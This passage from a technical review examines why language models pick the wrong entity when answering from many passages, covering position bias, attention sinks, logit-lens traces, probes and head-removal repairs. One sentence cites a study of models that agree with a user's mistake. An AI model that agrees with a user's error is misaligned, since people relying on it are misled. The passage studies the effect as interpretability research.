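The causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so early tokens have more routes to the answer. If the Alder passage comes first, information from "Marta" can reach "by" directly or through any token in the Birch passage, while information from "Tomas" can travel only through the tokens after that name.

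Xinyi Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, calculated how these routes add up over many layers. They analyzed a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs or residual stream. For each route from token $j$ to token $i$, they multiplied the attention weights along the way, then added up all the routes. The total, $P^{(t)}(i \leftarrow j)$, is the share of token $i$'s content at layer $t$ that comes from token $j$. For every token after the first, they proved that

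$$P^{(t)}(i \leftarrow j) \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^{t}, \qquad j > 1$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1, with $\varepsilon$ small enough to keep the bracket positive. The limit on a token's share shrinks with every layer, and it shrinks faster for later tokens. With unlimited depth, all the content comes from the first token, whatever the words are.

A three-token prompt shows the effect. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over everything it can read. The last token's content then comes from these sources:

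| Attention layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |

The first token gains an advantage in this example, even though no layer favours it, because the second and third tokens already contain some of its content when the next layer reads them.

Real transformers also have a residual stream, which carries each token's own content forward. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) added this to the analysis and found that the first token no longer has to dominate, even with unlimited depth. At ordinary depths, the mask, the residual stream and the model's position encoding together produce broad, often U-shaped patterns of influence.

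### Position encodings and nearby tokens

Most models also encode the distance between tokens, which can favour nearby text. One method, ALiBi, lowers each attention score in proportion to that distance. The more common method, RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so their attention score depends on how far apart they are.

Within one layer, both methods can favour nearby tokens, but the causal mask shifts influence toward earlier tokens as layers are added. For an ALiBi-style penalty of $m$ per token, Xinyi Wu and colleagues found that after $t$ layers the most influential token is roughly $t/(e^m-1)$ positions back. With $m = 0.1$, that is about 300 tokens at layer 32 and 600 at layer 64. A larger penalty shortens this distance, which favours later text.

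RoPE's preference for nearby text is weaker. The analysis considers only the dimensions of the query and key that rotate most slowly, because Barbero and colleagues observed that models mainly use those. These dimensions typically rotate by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Over 3,000 tokens, roughly the length of a 20-passage prompt, this adds up to only 17 degrees.

In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Ziqi Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of causal attention and RoPE in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They blocked attention between passages but kept RoPE, then compared how accuracy varied with passage position with and without the block. The differences suggested that causal attention generally favours early passages and RoPE favours late ones, although the last position didn't fit this pattern. Blocking attention between passages also removes useful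 context, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of position.

### The first token as an attention sink

An attention sink is a position, often the first token, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Softmax never sets a weight to exactly zero, so every later token gives the first one some attention. Xinyi Wu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which replacing softmax with a function that can give zero weight weakened the sinks. Their theory also fits the finding that sinks spread over a whole block of opening tokens when every token can read that block.

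An attention sink doesn't necessarily favour the first passage. The first token usually belongs to the instructions or marks the start of the text, and it isn't a designer's name. If a head puts 60% of its attention on that token, 40% remains for everything else, but the ratio of attention on "Marta" to attention on "Tomas" can stay the same. The head would then support both names less, so other influences would have more effect on which one the model chooses.

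### Architecture or training data

Researchers disagree about whether the U-shape comes from the architecture alone. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) calculates that it already exists in an untrained transformer without position encodings, because the mask favours the start of the prompt and the residual stream preserves the final token. But the final token in the bridge prompt is "by", so this result doesn't explain why a model should favour the last passage. Chowdhury also doesn't claim that training can't overcome the bias.

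Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the U-shaped curve to what models have to retrieve during training. Models trained on tasks that required information from far back favoured early text, those trained on tasks that relied mostly on recent text favoured late text, and those trained on both showed the U-shape.

Experiments by Xinyi Wu and colleagues on small networks also suggest that the training data contributes to the bias. Each network read eight labelled items and had to give the label of the one that matched a query. When the match was equally likely at every position, deeper networks favoured early items more strongly, but no U-shaped preference for both ends appeared. That preference appeared when the match was always first or last in the training data and the network had position encodings. With a causal mask but no position encodings,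 the network learned to favour only the first position.

These results don't directly contradict Chowdhury's, because he calculates influence before training and the other studies measure accuracy afterwards. The mask probably gives models an initial bias toward early text, which training and position encodings can strengthen or offset. That would be consistent with models such as Llama-2-7B, which favoured only late passages.

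### Subtracting the effect of position

If position distorts attention, correcting the attention should improve answers. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, tested this on two models with seven billion parameters, Vicuna and Tulu 2. They assumed that the attention a passage $x$ receives at place $k$ is a sum of its relevance, a positional bias and some noise:

$$\text{Attn}(x,k) = \text{rel}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \text{noise}$$

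The correction has four steps:

1. Measure the average attention on the tokens of each passage.
2. Put a dummy passage in each place and measure the attention it receives there.
3. Subtract the dummy's attention from the real passage's, which cancels the bias of that place.
4. Convert the differences into shares with a softmax, and rescale the attention on each passage to match them, keeping the total unchanged.

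For example, suppose the first passage receives 0.08 and the tenth 0.05, while the dummy receives 0.07 and 0.02 in the same positions. Subtracting the dummy's values gives corrected values of 0.01 and 0.03, so the tenth passage now ranks higher.

Hsieh and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing the differences in attention between pairs of passages at one position with the differences at another. The two sets of differences had a rank correlation of 0.76, so a simple sum is a reasonable approximation. When the target passage was in the middle of 20, corrected attention ranked it among the top three 68% of the time, compared with 21% for raw attention. Vicuna could therefore often detect that the passage was relevant, even though the passage's position hid this in the raw weights.

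They then applied the correction in the last 16 of the models' 32 layers. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages before and after the correction. NaturalQuestions is the dataset Liu and colleagues used. SynthWiki contains articles about invented people, so the models can't answer from memory.

| Model and dataset | Target 1st | Target 10th | Target 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, NaturalQuestions | 71.9% → 66.4% | 47.3% → 56.2% | 50.7% → 51.8% |
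| Tulu, NaturalQuestions | 56.9% → 57.2% | 35.3% → 43.1% | 46.6% → 61.5% |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | 53.7% → 57.8% | 43.6% → 51.2% | 60.2% → 68.8% |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | 80.4% → 82.2% | 60.3% → 75.2% | 95.8% → 96.1% |

The gains when the target passage was in the middle support the account, because the researchers changed only the attention. But Vicuna lost 5.5 points on NaturalQuestions when the target came first, so its average gain on that dataset was only 1.5 points. The method also needs extra runs of the model in proportion to the number of passages. Reordering the passages by the attention they receive did better on average than this method for Vicuna on NaturalQuestions and Tulu on SynthWiki, and worse in the other two cases.

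### Removing the order of passages

Ziqi Wang and colleagues developed PINE, a method that makes the output independent of the order of the passages. With PINE, each word can attend to every other passage, including later ones, but only to earlier words within its own passage.

The model still needs distances for its position encoding, so PINE assigns new ones. It first calculates attention scores without position encoding and averages them over each passage to measure its relevance. When the model processes the Alder passage, PINE treats that passage as the last one and places the most relevant of the others closest to it. For tokens after the passages, such as "by", it also places the most relevant passages closest. It repeats this in every layer and head. Because the calculation doesn't use the passages' original order, the model gives the same answer for every order.

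On the NaturalQuestions test with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, PINE scored 1.2 points above the normal model's average with 10 passages and 2.0 points below it with 20. PINE avoids the low scores that the normal model gets with the worst passage placements, but also loses the high scores it gets with the best ones. Ziqi Wang and colleagues suspect that PINE's relevance scores become less reliable with many passages. Their unoptimized code also took about eight times as long as the normal model with 20 passages.

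Passage order can't explain the errors that remain under PINE. A model could still confuse Marta with Tomas because their passages are similar, or because it has lost the link between designer and bridge.

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) gives further evidence that attention affects the curve. In three sizes of Qwen3, raising attention to a broad middle region, from the 5th to the 25th passage, improved accuracy there and could flatten or reverse the U-shape. Raising attention to all passages sometimes made the curve slightly worse.

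None of these experiments identifies particular heads that cause the bias. Hsieh and colleagues changed all heads in the upper half of the network, and PINE changes every head. Li and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues (2025) that reduces position bias by scaling a single channel, or coordinate, of the model's internal vectors. This suggests at least part of the bias has a simple representation.

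### Which wrong name the model gives

The attention corrections show that position can reduce attention to the target passage and that restoring it can improve accuracy, but not that the model had been answering from the first or last passage. With too little attention on "Marta", the model might name Tomas, make up a name or say that it doesn't know. Liu and colleagues scored only whether the right answer appeared, and no count of rival names in the wrong answers was reported for either attention correction.

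Hsieh and colleagues come closest to providing the missing evidence. For errors Vicuna made when the target passage was tenth of 20, they compared the wording of each response with every passage, giving more weight to rare words. The responses resembled the first passage most, even after the passages were shuffled. In 526 of 712 errors (74%), the most similar passage was in the half that received more attention, compared with 50% expected by chance. But shared wording doesn't prove that the model took its answer from that passage. A response about the Alder Bridge could resemble a passage about the bridge's repairs and still contain an invented designer.

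Li and colleagues classified 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with long reasoning than without it. They judged that in 38% of these questions, the model without long reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting information. Some of these errors may be wrong-passage answers, but the classification doesn't record which passage supplied the answer.

A choice between two options is easier to interpret because there is only one wrong option. Ziqi Wang and colleagues asked models to pick the better of two responses. Qwen1.5-4B was right 76.6% of the time when the better response came second, but only 29.5% when it came first. Assuming it always picked one of the two, it chose the second response about three quarters of the time. So position can lead a model to a particular wrong option, at least when a small model judges whole responses.

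The most direct evidence for names in passages is the position bias in Feng and Steinhardt's swaps, where moving a candidate later raised its score. This is evidence of a preference for a particular rival in short prompts with a few candidates, but not in lists of 20 passages.

If attention to the ends is responsible for errors in longer lists, the model should wrongly name the first or last designer, whereas the blurred sense of position from the long-list swaps should lead it to name one near the correct designer. A researcher could test this by keeping the Alder passage tenth, changing which rival comes first, and recording whether the wrong name changes too.

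## Layer-by-layer tracing of where the wrong entity overtakes the right one

A model could wrongly answer "Tomas" because of where the competing passage appears, because a name is repeated, or because it confuses which designer goes with which bridge. These causes may act at different depths in the network. To look for the layer where the wrong name overtakes the right one, a researcher can apply the logit lens after every layer and compare the two names' scores at the answer position.

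### Three histories of the same mistake

After layer $l$, the researcher takes the state at "by", normalises it as the model does before its output, and compares the two names:

$$d_l = (u_{\text{Marta}} - u_{\text{Tomas}})\cdot \text{Norm}(x^{l})$$

Here $u$ is the direction in the unembedding matrix that stands for a name. Marta leads when $d_l$ is positive. After the last layer, $d_l$ is the model's actual logit difference, so it must be negative if the model prefers "Tomas". The earlier values can differ, as in these invented traces from a model with 32 layers:

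| History | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | Layer 32 | Can a probe read "Marta"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta never leads | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.5 | No |
| Marta leads, then falls behind | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −1.5 | Yes, at least in the middle |
| Marta stays readable but never leads | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Yes |

If Marta never leads and no probe can find her name, the model probably lost the link or selected the wrong designer before any name reached "by". If she leads until layer 24, the model apparently found the right name and later layers put Tomas ahead. If a probe can read her name but she never leads, her name reached "by" with too little support. The lens gives the same numbers in the first and third cases, so telling them apart requires a probe as well.

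*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) traces wrong answers to questions about code. It defines the decisive crossover as the first layer after which the wrong answer stays ahead of the right one. Reading the residual stream before and after each attention and MLP block then shows which blocks changed the gap between the two answers' scores. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) applies this method to conflicting facts stored in a model's weights. For names that span several tokens, *TRACE* (2026) scores each whole candidate at every layer and adjusts for its length.

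### Wrong candidates and missing candidates

Karim and colleagues studied errors at the answer position in detail, but they used probes and patching and did not trace logits through the layers. Their two-key task, which resembles the bridge question, assigns values to KEY1 and KEY2 and requires the model to give KEY1's value. Their ordering task assigns a single key three values in turn and requires the first, which is more like naming the first of three successive designers of one bridge.

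The two margins that sort their errors have these formulas, with $z$ for a token's logit, $C$ for a set of about 50 candidate words, and $v^*$ for the correct one:

$$\text{GateGap} = \max_{v\in C} z(v) - \max_{x\notin C} z(x), \qquad \text{ValueGap} = z(v^*) - \max_{v\in C,\; v\neq v^*} z(v)$$

A wrong candidate means a positive GateGap and a negative ValueGap. Each row of the table covers 800 prompts:

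| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Accuracy | Errors that were a wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Two keys | 256 | 10.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordering | 256 | 4.3% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Two keys | 256 | 27.6% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Ordering | 256 | 6.1% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Two keys | 256 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordering | 256 | 80.1% | 98.7% |
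| Llama-3.2-3B | Two keys | 2,048 | 38.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordering | 2,048 | 0.1% | 53.9% |

Karim and colleagues give a range of 65% to 100% for the two-key task, but this excludes the instruction-tuned Qwen model, at 59.8%. Gemma's 100% is based on about four errors. A wrong candidate also wasn't necessarily the rival value, because the candidate set included 48 other words.

The filler in these tests repeated the rival value 12 times, which affected the kind of error. When the filler was a single repeated token instead, most of Qwen2.5-3B's errors on the two-key task weren't candidates at all. Only 20.8% were a wrong candidate at 256 tokens, and 1.3% at 512. Even so, the right value ranked first among the candidates in only 6.9% of prompts at 256 tokens, compared with 77.9% in a version with one key and the same filler, although it probably stood closer to the question in that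 version. Assigning a value to a second key can therefore push the right value below another candidate even when the model outputs something that isn't a candidate.

### What the probe can prove

Karim and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-3B's state at the answer position and tested them on trials where the model chose a wrong candidate. On the two-key task with 256 filler tokens, the probe identified the right value in 1.9% of these errors before the first layer, 8.3% after a middle layer and 73.9% at the last layer. With 512 filler tokens, the last-layer figure fell to 39.0%. On the ordering task, the last-layer figure was 35.4% with 256 filler tokens and 12.4% with 512.

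These results seem to fit the case where the right value stays readable but never leads. But the study probed only three depths and used no lens, so the right value could have led briefly somewhere in the upper half of the network.

The larger problem is that the two-key task always asks for KEY1, so a probe can succeed by tracking the first value. A probe can also use repetition, because the rival appears more than a dozen times and the right value only once.

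The 2% chance level also assumes a guess among all 50 candidates. A probe that only recognised the two assigned values and picked one at random would score 50%. The 73.9% score is clearly above that, but the 39.0% score at 512 tokens is below it. For the ordering task, picking one of the three assigned values at random would score 33%, so neither score there shows much more than the presence of the words.

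They also express the gap between probe and output as a ratio of information used to information available. With $V$ for the right value, $H$ for the hidden state and $Y$ for the model's best candidate,

$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

A low ratio means the state contains much more information about the right value than the model's choice does. But the ratio has the same weakness as the probe, since $I(V;H)$ includes information about the first value whether or not the state links that value to the question.

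An earlier study, *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), avoided this problem by training probes to predict where the right item stood in the input. The models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, received either 100 random key-value pairs or 30 documents. In the random lists, only the key in the question distinguishes the right pair from the others, so the probe must use information that depends on the question. The probe found the right position almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly. Lu and colleagues called this "know but don't tell".

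Lu and colleagues acknowledge that representing a value's location isn't the same as representing the value. A model could identify the seventh passage correctly and then copy a name from the eighth. Ravulapalli and colleagues probed for the value itself and checked that the probe's output depended on the question. Their margin of about 20 percentage points over a random pick is therefore better evidence than the 74% figure that the model's state can still contain the right value when its answer is wrong.

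### Late attention and late MLPs

To find where the errors arise, Karim and colleagues paired failing runs with successful ones. Both prompts had the same keys and values in the same places, but the filler was random in the successful run and repeated the rival in the failing one. They copied the output of one attention or MLP block from the successful run into the failing run, covering the last eight layers of each model. With $m$ for the right value's logit minus the rival's,

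$$\text{restoration} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{failing}}}{m_{\text{successful}} - m_{\text{failing}}}$$

A restoration of 1 would close the whole gap between the runs. Restoration was highest for attention, at 0.18 in layer 33 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 0.23 in layer 21 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.36 in the last layer of Gemma-2-2b-it. For the last MLP, it was −0.20 in Qwen and −0.19 in Gemma, but +0.07 in Llama. Qwen was tested on the two-key task and the other two models on the ordering task. Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention restores the right binding and late MLPs corrupt it.

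The failing run did better with attention outputs from the successful run. The MLP results are harder to interpret. Only the output step follows the last MLP, so a negative restoration means that this MLP's output favoured the right value less in the successful run than in the failing run. The last MLP may work against the right value in both runs, but it can't explain why one of them failed. It might oppose whichever value is ahead, much as copy-suppressing heads do. Averages can mislead here too. For the MLP in Gemma's layer 23, mean restoration was −0.16 although the mean margin rose slightly.

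Individual attention heads in Gemma also had opposite effects on the ordering task. Removing head 2 in layer 25 raised the right value's margin over the rival by 0.51, while removing head 3 in layer 22 lowered it by 0.32.

Restating the right key and value every 128 tokens in the filler before the question had a much larger effect than any patch. Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 on the two-key task with 1,024 filler tokens, and from 0% to 76.3% on the ordering task. But the restatements put a new copy of the answer close to the question, so the model can answer without the distant one, and we can't tell from the recovery which step had failed. Karim and colleagues designed controls that insert an irrelevant or wrong statement instead, but they report no results for them.

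Restating failed in one case, when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stayed at 0.3% on the ordering task with 2,048 filler tokens. Karim and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer offering a candidate. But the average ValueGap was −1.35, so the right value also tended to trail another candidate.

On a more natural task with notes and shuffled answer options, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 43.5% without filler and 43.0% with 2,048 filler tokens, so distance is very unlikely to be the main cause of those errors.

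### Answers that lead and then collapse

*In-Context Fixation* (Ming Liu, 2026) traces where a wrong label overtakes the right one. Liu showed models eight examples all labeled "cat", then a description of a dog, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and the models answered "cat". In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" in nearly 100% of cases at layers 9 to 11, but in none by layer 14.

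With balanced examples, the share was also near 100% in the middle layers, then fell to 49%. So the late layers reduced support for "dog" even without misleading labels, and the misleading labels account for the rest of the drop. The middle layers also may not have identified the animal as a dog. The score covers only descriptions of dogs, so a lens that favoured "dog" for every animal would also reach 100%. Tracing descriptions of cats in the same layers would test this.

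Liu confirmed with patching that attention outputs affect the answer. Replacing them in the five most influential layers with outputs from the balanced prompt recovered 89% of the lost probability. Those layers included 7, 9 and 10, where the lens either showed no sign of the collapse yet or still had the right label ahead. Part of the cause was therefore present before the wrong label overtook the right one.

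These errors differ from wrong-passage answers in what the model can copy. The misleading examples never contain the label "dog", so the model has to prefer what it can infer from the description to the only label in the prompt. The bridge prompt contains both names, so the model can copy either one.

Other studies report late reversals on different tasks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) finds that when models count letters, the right count is often readable in earlier layers, but late layers, mainly the last MLP, then reduce its probability. In *From Brewing to Resolution*, 82 of 84 traces that ended in a wrong digit had a decisive crossover.

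The wrong answer does not always overtake the right one in the late layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares runs in which models agree with a user's mistake with runs in which they don't. The difference between these runs peaked before the last layer and then shrank in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but kept growing to the end in Llama-3.1-70B. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines prompts whose examples support two different rules, and finds that both rules gain probability together in the late layers, so neither has an early lead for the other to overtake.

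### Traces on prompts with several passages

No published work appears to trace both the right entity and a same-type rival from another passage through the layers of a model that then answers wrongly. The available traces each cover only part of this.

Lu and colleagues applied the logit lens to their 30-document prompts, but tracked only the right answer. Support for it hardly depended on the position of the right document until layer 20, and peaked at layer 31, just before the end. When the right document came last, support rose most in the middle layers but was the lowest of any position after the final layer. This could be a late reversal, or the final layer could have redistributed probability to words that aren't names. Tracking the rival names as well would help distinguish these possibilities.

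*Optimizing Multi-Hop Document Retrieval Through Intermediate Representations* (2025) uses the lens on questions that need several steps, where the answer to an earlier step becomes visible before the final answer. If the question asked where the designer of the Alder Bridge was born, "Marta" might lead in the middle layers as a useful step, and it would not be a mistake for a city's name to overtake hers.

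The closest example with two names of the same type is *Back Attention* (2025), which compares the logits of "Maria" and "Leopold" for a prompt about Mozart's mother (Leopold was his father). In Llama2-7B, the difference at the last position grew sharply after layers 19 and 20. But the model recalled these facts from memory rather than reading them in a passage, and the averages include only correct answers.

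Some evidence suggests that distractors interfere well before any name reaches the output. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) reports that distractors delay when a model's state at the subject of a question properly reflects the surrounding context. If that happened at the second "Alder", the later layers might select a designer before the model's state identified the right bridge, and Marta would never be the leading candidate. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026) loads documents into a model as small changes to its weights instead of text in the prompt. In Gemma, probes best distinguished the right document from distractors around layers 6 to 10, after the distractors had begun to interfere.

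Even at the last layer, a model may not fully separate relevant passages from distracting ones. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) finds that the states for relevant and distracting documents still overlap there. The study compares whole prompts, so it doesn't show which name the model ranked higher.

### Why a crossing can mislead

The lens can misread middle layers, which may not represent words as the last layer does. It can also miss a choice that the model makes before the answer position contains any name. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, the answer position went from holding only pointers and positions to being dominated by the name within two layers. If the earlier state already pointed to Tomas's passage, a small lead for Marta in the lens would mean nothing, and the later crossing would show when Tomas's name appeared there rather than when the model chose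 it.

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests which layers of Qwen3-8B can copy a name from the prompt. Each prompt contained one name, and only a short run of layers was allowed to read it. The model never recovered the name when those layers were in the first half of its 36. Layers around the 20th and near the end contributed most, with a weaker region between them. If a trace of this model showed one name ahead of another at layer 10, that lead would therefore be hard to trust. The two groups of copying layers could in principle favour different names, so that one really does overtake the other, but prompts with a single name can't test this.

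Their experiments also show that a model can name the same person with different tokens. When they stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name, the model often named the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". A trace of only the token "Marta" could therefore miss growing support for "Klein".

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the tuned lens, a trained correction for each layer, makes early readings more faithful. It also finds that shallow layers promote the possible labels as a group and deeper layers select among them. An early lead may therefore reflect which word was easier to promote, before the model has compared the candidates.

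Averaging over prompts can show a lead that is absent from many of them. If Marta leads by 2 logits in half the prompts and trails by 1 in the rest, her average lead is 0.5 logits. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) traces right and wrong answers separately, which helps, but it combines all the lower-ranked options into one line. A trace of the bridges would need a separate line for each designer.

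The layer where the wrong entity overtakes the right one may contribute no more to the change than its neighbours, because the crossing only marks where a running total changes sign. Suppose the right answer, Marta, leads the wrong one, Tomas, by 0.9 after layer 20, and each later layer reduces that lead by 0.2. Tomas moves ahead at layer 25, although every layer from 21 onward contributed equally. In *From Brewing to Resolution*, removing the attention contribution at the crossover layer restored the right answer in only 17.0% of the cases the study had attributed to attention. Removing it across the late layers restored the right answer in 18.9%.

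Patching can locate a change without relying on the lens. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) copied states from a prompt about the language of Japan into one about the capital of France. Copying from middle layers mostly produced "French", so the state carried the request for a language but not yet the country. Copying from late layers mostly produced "Japanese". In Llama-3.2-3B, the shift from "French" to "Japanese" came at layer 18. In the bridge example, a researcher could copy the state at "by" from a prompt that the model gets wrong into a matched one that it gets right. The earliest layer from which the copied state reliably produces "Tomas" would show by what point that state contained enough to cause the error, even if the lens still ranked Marta above Tomas.

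## Trials of head removal, scaling and steering as repairs

If an attention head raises the logit for Tomas when the right answer is Marta, the obvious repair is to switch off that head. Researchers have also tried shifting attention toward the right passage, training the heads that copy, and steering the residual stream toward the right name.

A repair should correct many wrong answers, spoil few right ones, and work on prompts that the researchers didn't use to tune it. How the corrected and spoiled answers balance out depends on how good the model already is. Let $b$ be its accuracy before the repair, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the repair corrects, and $k$ the share of right answers that it keeps. Then

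$$\text{new accuracy} = bk + (1-b)\,r$$

Suppose a repair corrects 40% of wrong answers and keeps 90% of right ones. A model that was right half the time improves to 65%, but one that was right 90% of the time drops to 85%, because it has more right answers to lose. Most studies report only the overall accuracy or a change in logits, so these two rates remain unknown.

### Removing memory heads or context heads

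Head removal as a repair goes back to *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024). They gave eight models of up to 13 billion parameters prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", using only questions that the model could answer from memory.

The researchers scored each head by replacing "Rome" with a placeholder and using path patching to measure how much that head alone changed the gap between the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris". Context heads support the name in the prompt, and memory heads support the remembered one. The researchers removed heads from one group by setting their outputs to zero. They used separate development questions to choose the percentage of heads to remove for each model.

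Removing context heads raised the average share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only short sentences about capitals, then tested them on other relations and on longer texts about capitals. The table shows the share of answers from memory before and after they removed context heads:

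| Model | Capitals | Capitals, longer text | Official languages | Countries | Continents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59% → 98% | 47% → 93% | 42% → 74% | 37% → 51% | 42% → 53% |
| GPT-J | 38% → 93% | 43% → 77% | 42% → 63% | 54% → 59% | 43% → 75% |
| Llama-2-7B | 46% → 98% | 96% → 98% | 19% → 74% | 53% → 77% | 31% → 91% |

The heads worked on every relation, though usually less well than on capitals. Removing heads could also damage answers. When the researchers removed memory heads from GPT-J, 27% of its answers about continents came from neither memory nor the prompt.

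Jin and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 real questions, each with five passages from a search system. Removing heads that worked against the use of context raised the recall of right answers by 6.2% on average. This test is closer to the bridge problem, but it doesn't show how many right answers the models lost or whether they had previously answered from the wrong passage. Jin and colleagues say the effect of removal on the models' other abilities "remains unexplored".

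Another of their experiments gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false sentence about a country's capital. The model answered with the true capital 97.6% of the time, apparently by copying the name from the prompt instead of recalling it. But the facts it had memorized could still influence which name it copied. A model has no memorized facts about invented bridges, and the researchers didn't test head removal on the two-sentence capital prompts.

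### Removing entrainment heads

Niu and colleagues were the first to remove entrainment heads, and they used a separate set for each relation. A search system may return passages about many relations at once, so a practical repair would need a single set for all of them.

Liu and Chu looked for one in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They searched for heads separately on 16 relations and kept those that turned up in at least eight of the searches, about 2% to 4% of each model's heads. They measured entrainment on whole sentences, as the rise in a planted sentence's average log-probability per token. The table gives averages over the six models, with accuracy measured on freely written answers:

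| Heads removed | Entrainment | Change in accuracy without planted sentence | Change in accuracy with planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | (77.5%) | (60.7%) |
| Random | 2.01 | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Separate set for each relation | 0.05 | −6.8 points | +1.4 points |
| Shared set | 1.11 | −2.3 points | +3.8 points |

The separate sets almost eliminated entrainment and the shared set only halved it, but the shared set improved accuracy more. A repair can therefore reduce copying without correcting many answers. The planted sentence had lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, and even the shared set recovered less than a quarter of that.

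The results also varied by model. The instruction-tuned Llama improved from 77.7% to 82.2%, close to its 82.8% without the sentence. The base Gemma model improved only from 7.8% to 9.3%, and removing random heads helped it slightly more. Liu and Chu tested the shared heads on the same relations they used to find them, so their results don't show whether the set works on a new relation.

Zheng and Shi tested this transfer directly. Their prompts put a true sentence before a question of the same kind, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They covered 19 relations in four families, such as parts of objects and kinds of things. For each relation, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 heads, about 8% of the total, whose removal most increased the right answer's logit lead over the planted one. They then tested each set on all the relations:

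| Where they tested the heads | Average gain in the right answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Same relation | 4.72 |
| Another relation in the same family | 3.16 |
| A relation in a different family | 2.80 |

The planted sentence had reduced the lead by 3.86 on average, so heads found on one relation were useful even on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi also searched on a mixture of all the relations, and 75 of the 80 heads in this mixed set had appeared in at least one single-relation set. They found a similar shared core in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the wording weakened the effect, most of all for kinds of things, but it remained positive.

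Removing the mixed set did less harm to ordinary questions than removing the set found on capitals. On facts with no planted sentence, the right answer was among the model's top three in 82.9% of cases before removal and 84.1% after removing the mixed set. Removing the capitals set lowered this to 72.2%, and lowered it from 85.6% to 41.7% on questions about which constellation a star belongs to. A search on a single relation can evidently pick up heads that are necessary for recalling facts.

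Zheng and Shi measured logit leads rather than counting corrected answers. If the planted sentence reduces the lead of "Beijing" from 6 to 2, the model is right with or without the repair. They kept only cases where the model preferred the right answer without the planted sentence and the sentence reduced that answer's lead by at least 0.5. Across these cases, removing the mixed set of heads increased the lead by more than the sentence had reduced it. When they instead gave the heads the outputs they had produced without the planted sentence, this restored only 60% of the lost lead. Setting the heads to zero therefore does more than undo the effect of the sentence.

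### When the same heads copy both names

In the experiments with planted sentences, the model could recall the right answer, but in the bridge prompt it has to copy it.

Let $c_M$ and $c_T$ be the logits that a group of heads adds to "Marta" and "Tomas". Leaving aside self-repair by later components, removing the group changes Marta's lead by

$$\Delta = c_T - c_M$$

Removing heads helps only if they raise the logit of the wrong name more than that of the right one, and this can vary by prompt. Suppose a group of heads adds 3 to the logit of whichever designer earlier heads select, and those earlier heads select the right designer in nine prompts out of ten. Removing the group lowers the wrong name's logit by 3 in one prompt and the right name's by 3 in the other nine. A researcher who examined only the errors would still conclude that these heads caused them.

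A head that favours the last designer whatever the question would be a better one to remove. Removing it should help with questions about the Alder Bridge. But the head also supports the right answer to questions about the Birch Bridge, so a fair test has to include questions about both bridges.

Some evidence suggests that the two sets of heads overlap. The name movers in GPT-2 small can copy either name, and removing copying heads from OLMo-2-7B made it much worse at choosing pronouns. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) question even the division between memory heads and context heads. They found that highly influential heads can support both the remembered answer and the one in the prompt.

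One of Zheng and Shi's side-effect tests, which required the model to learn arbitrary pairings from the prompt, was closer to the bridge problem. Removing the mixed set left the share of correct first choices at 31.6%, but the share with the correct answer in the top ten fell from 66.9% to 61.0%. The drop was largest for pairings with made-up labels, which the model can't answer from memory. The ten-head intrusion removal has the same problem.

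### Raising attention to the right passage

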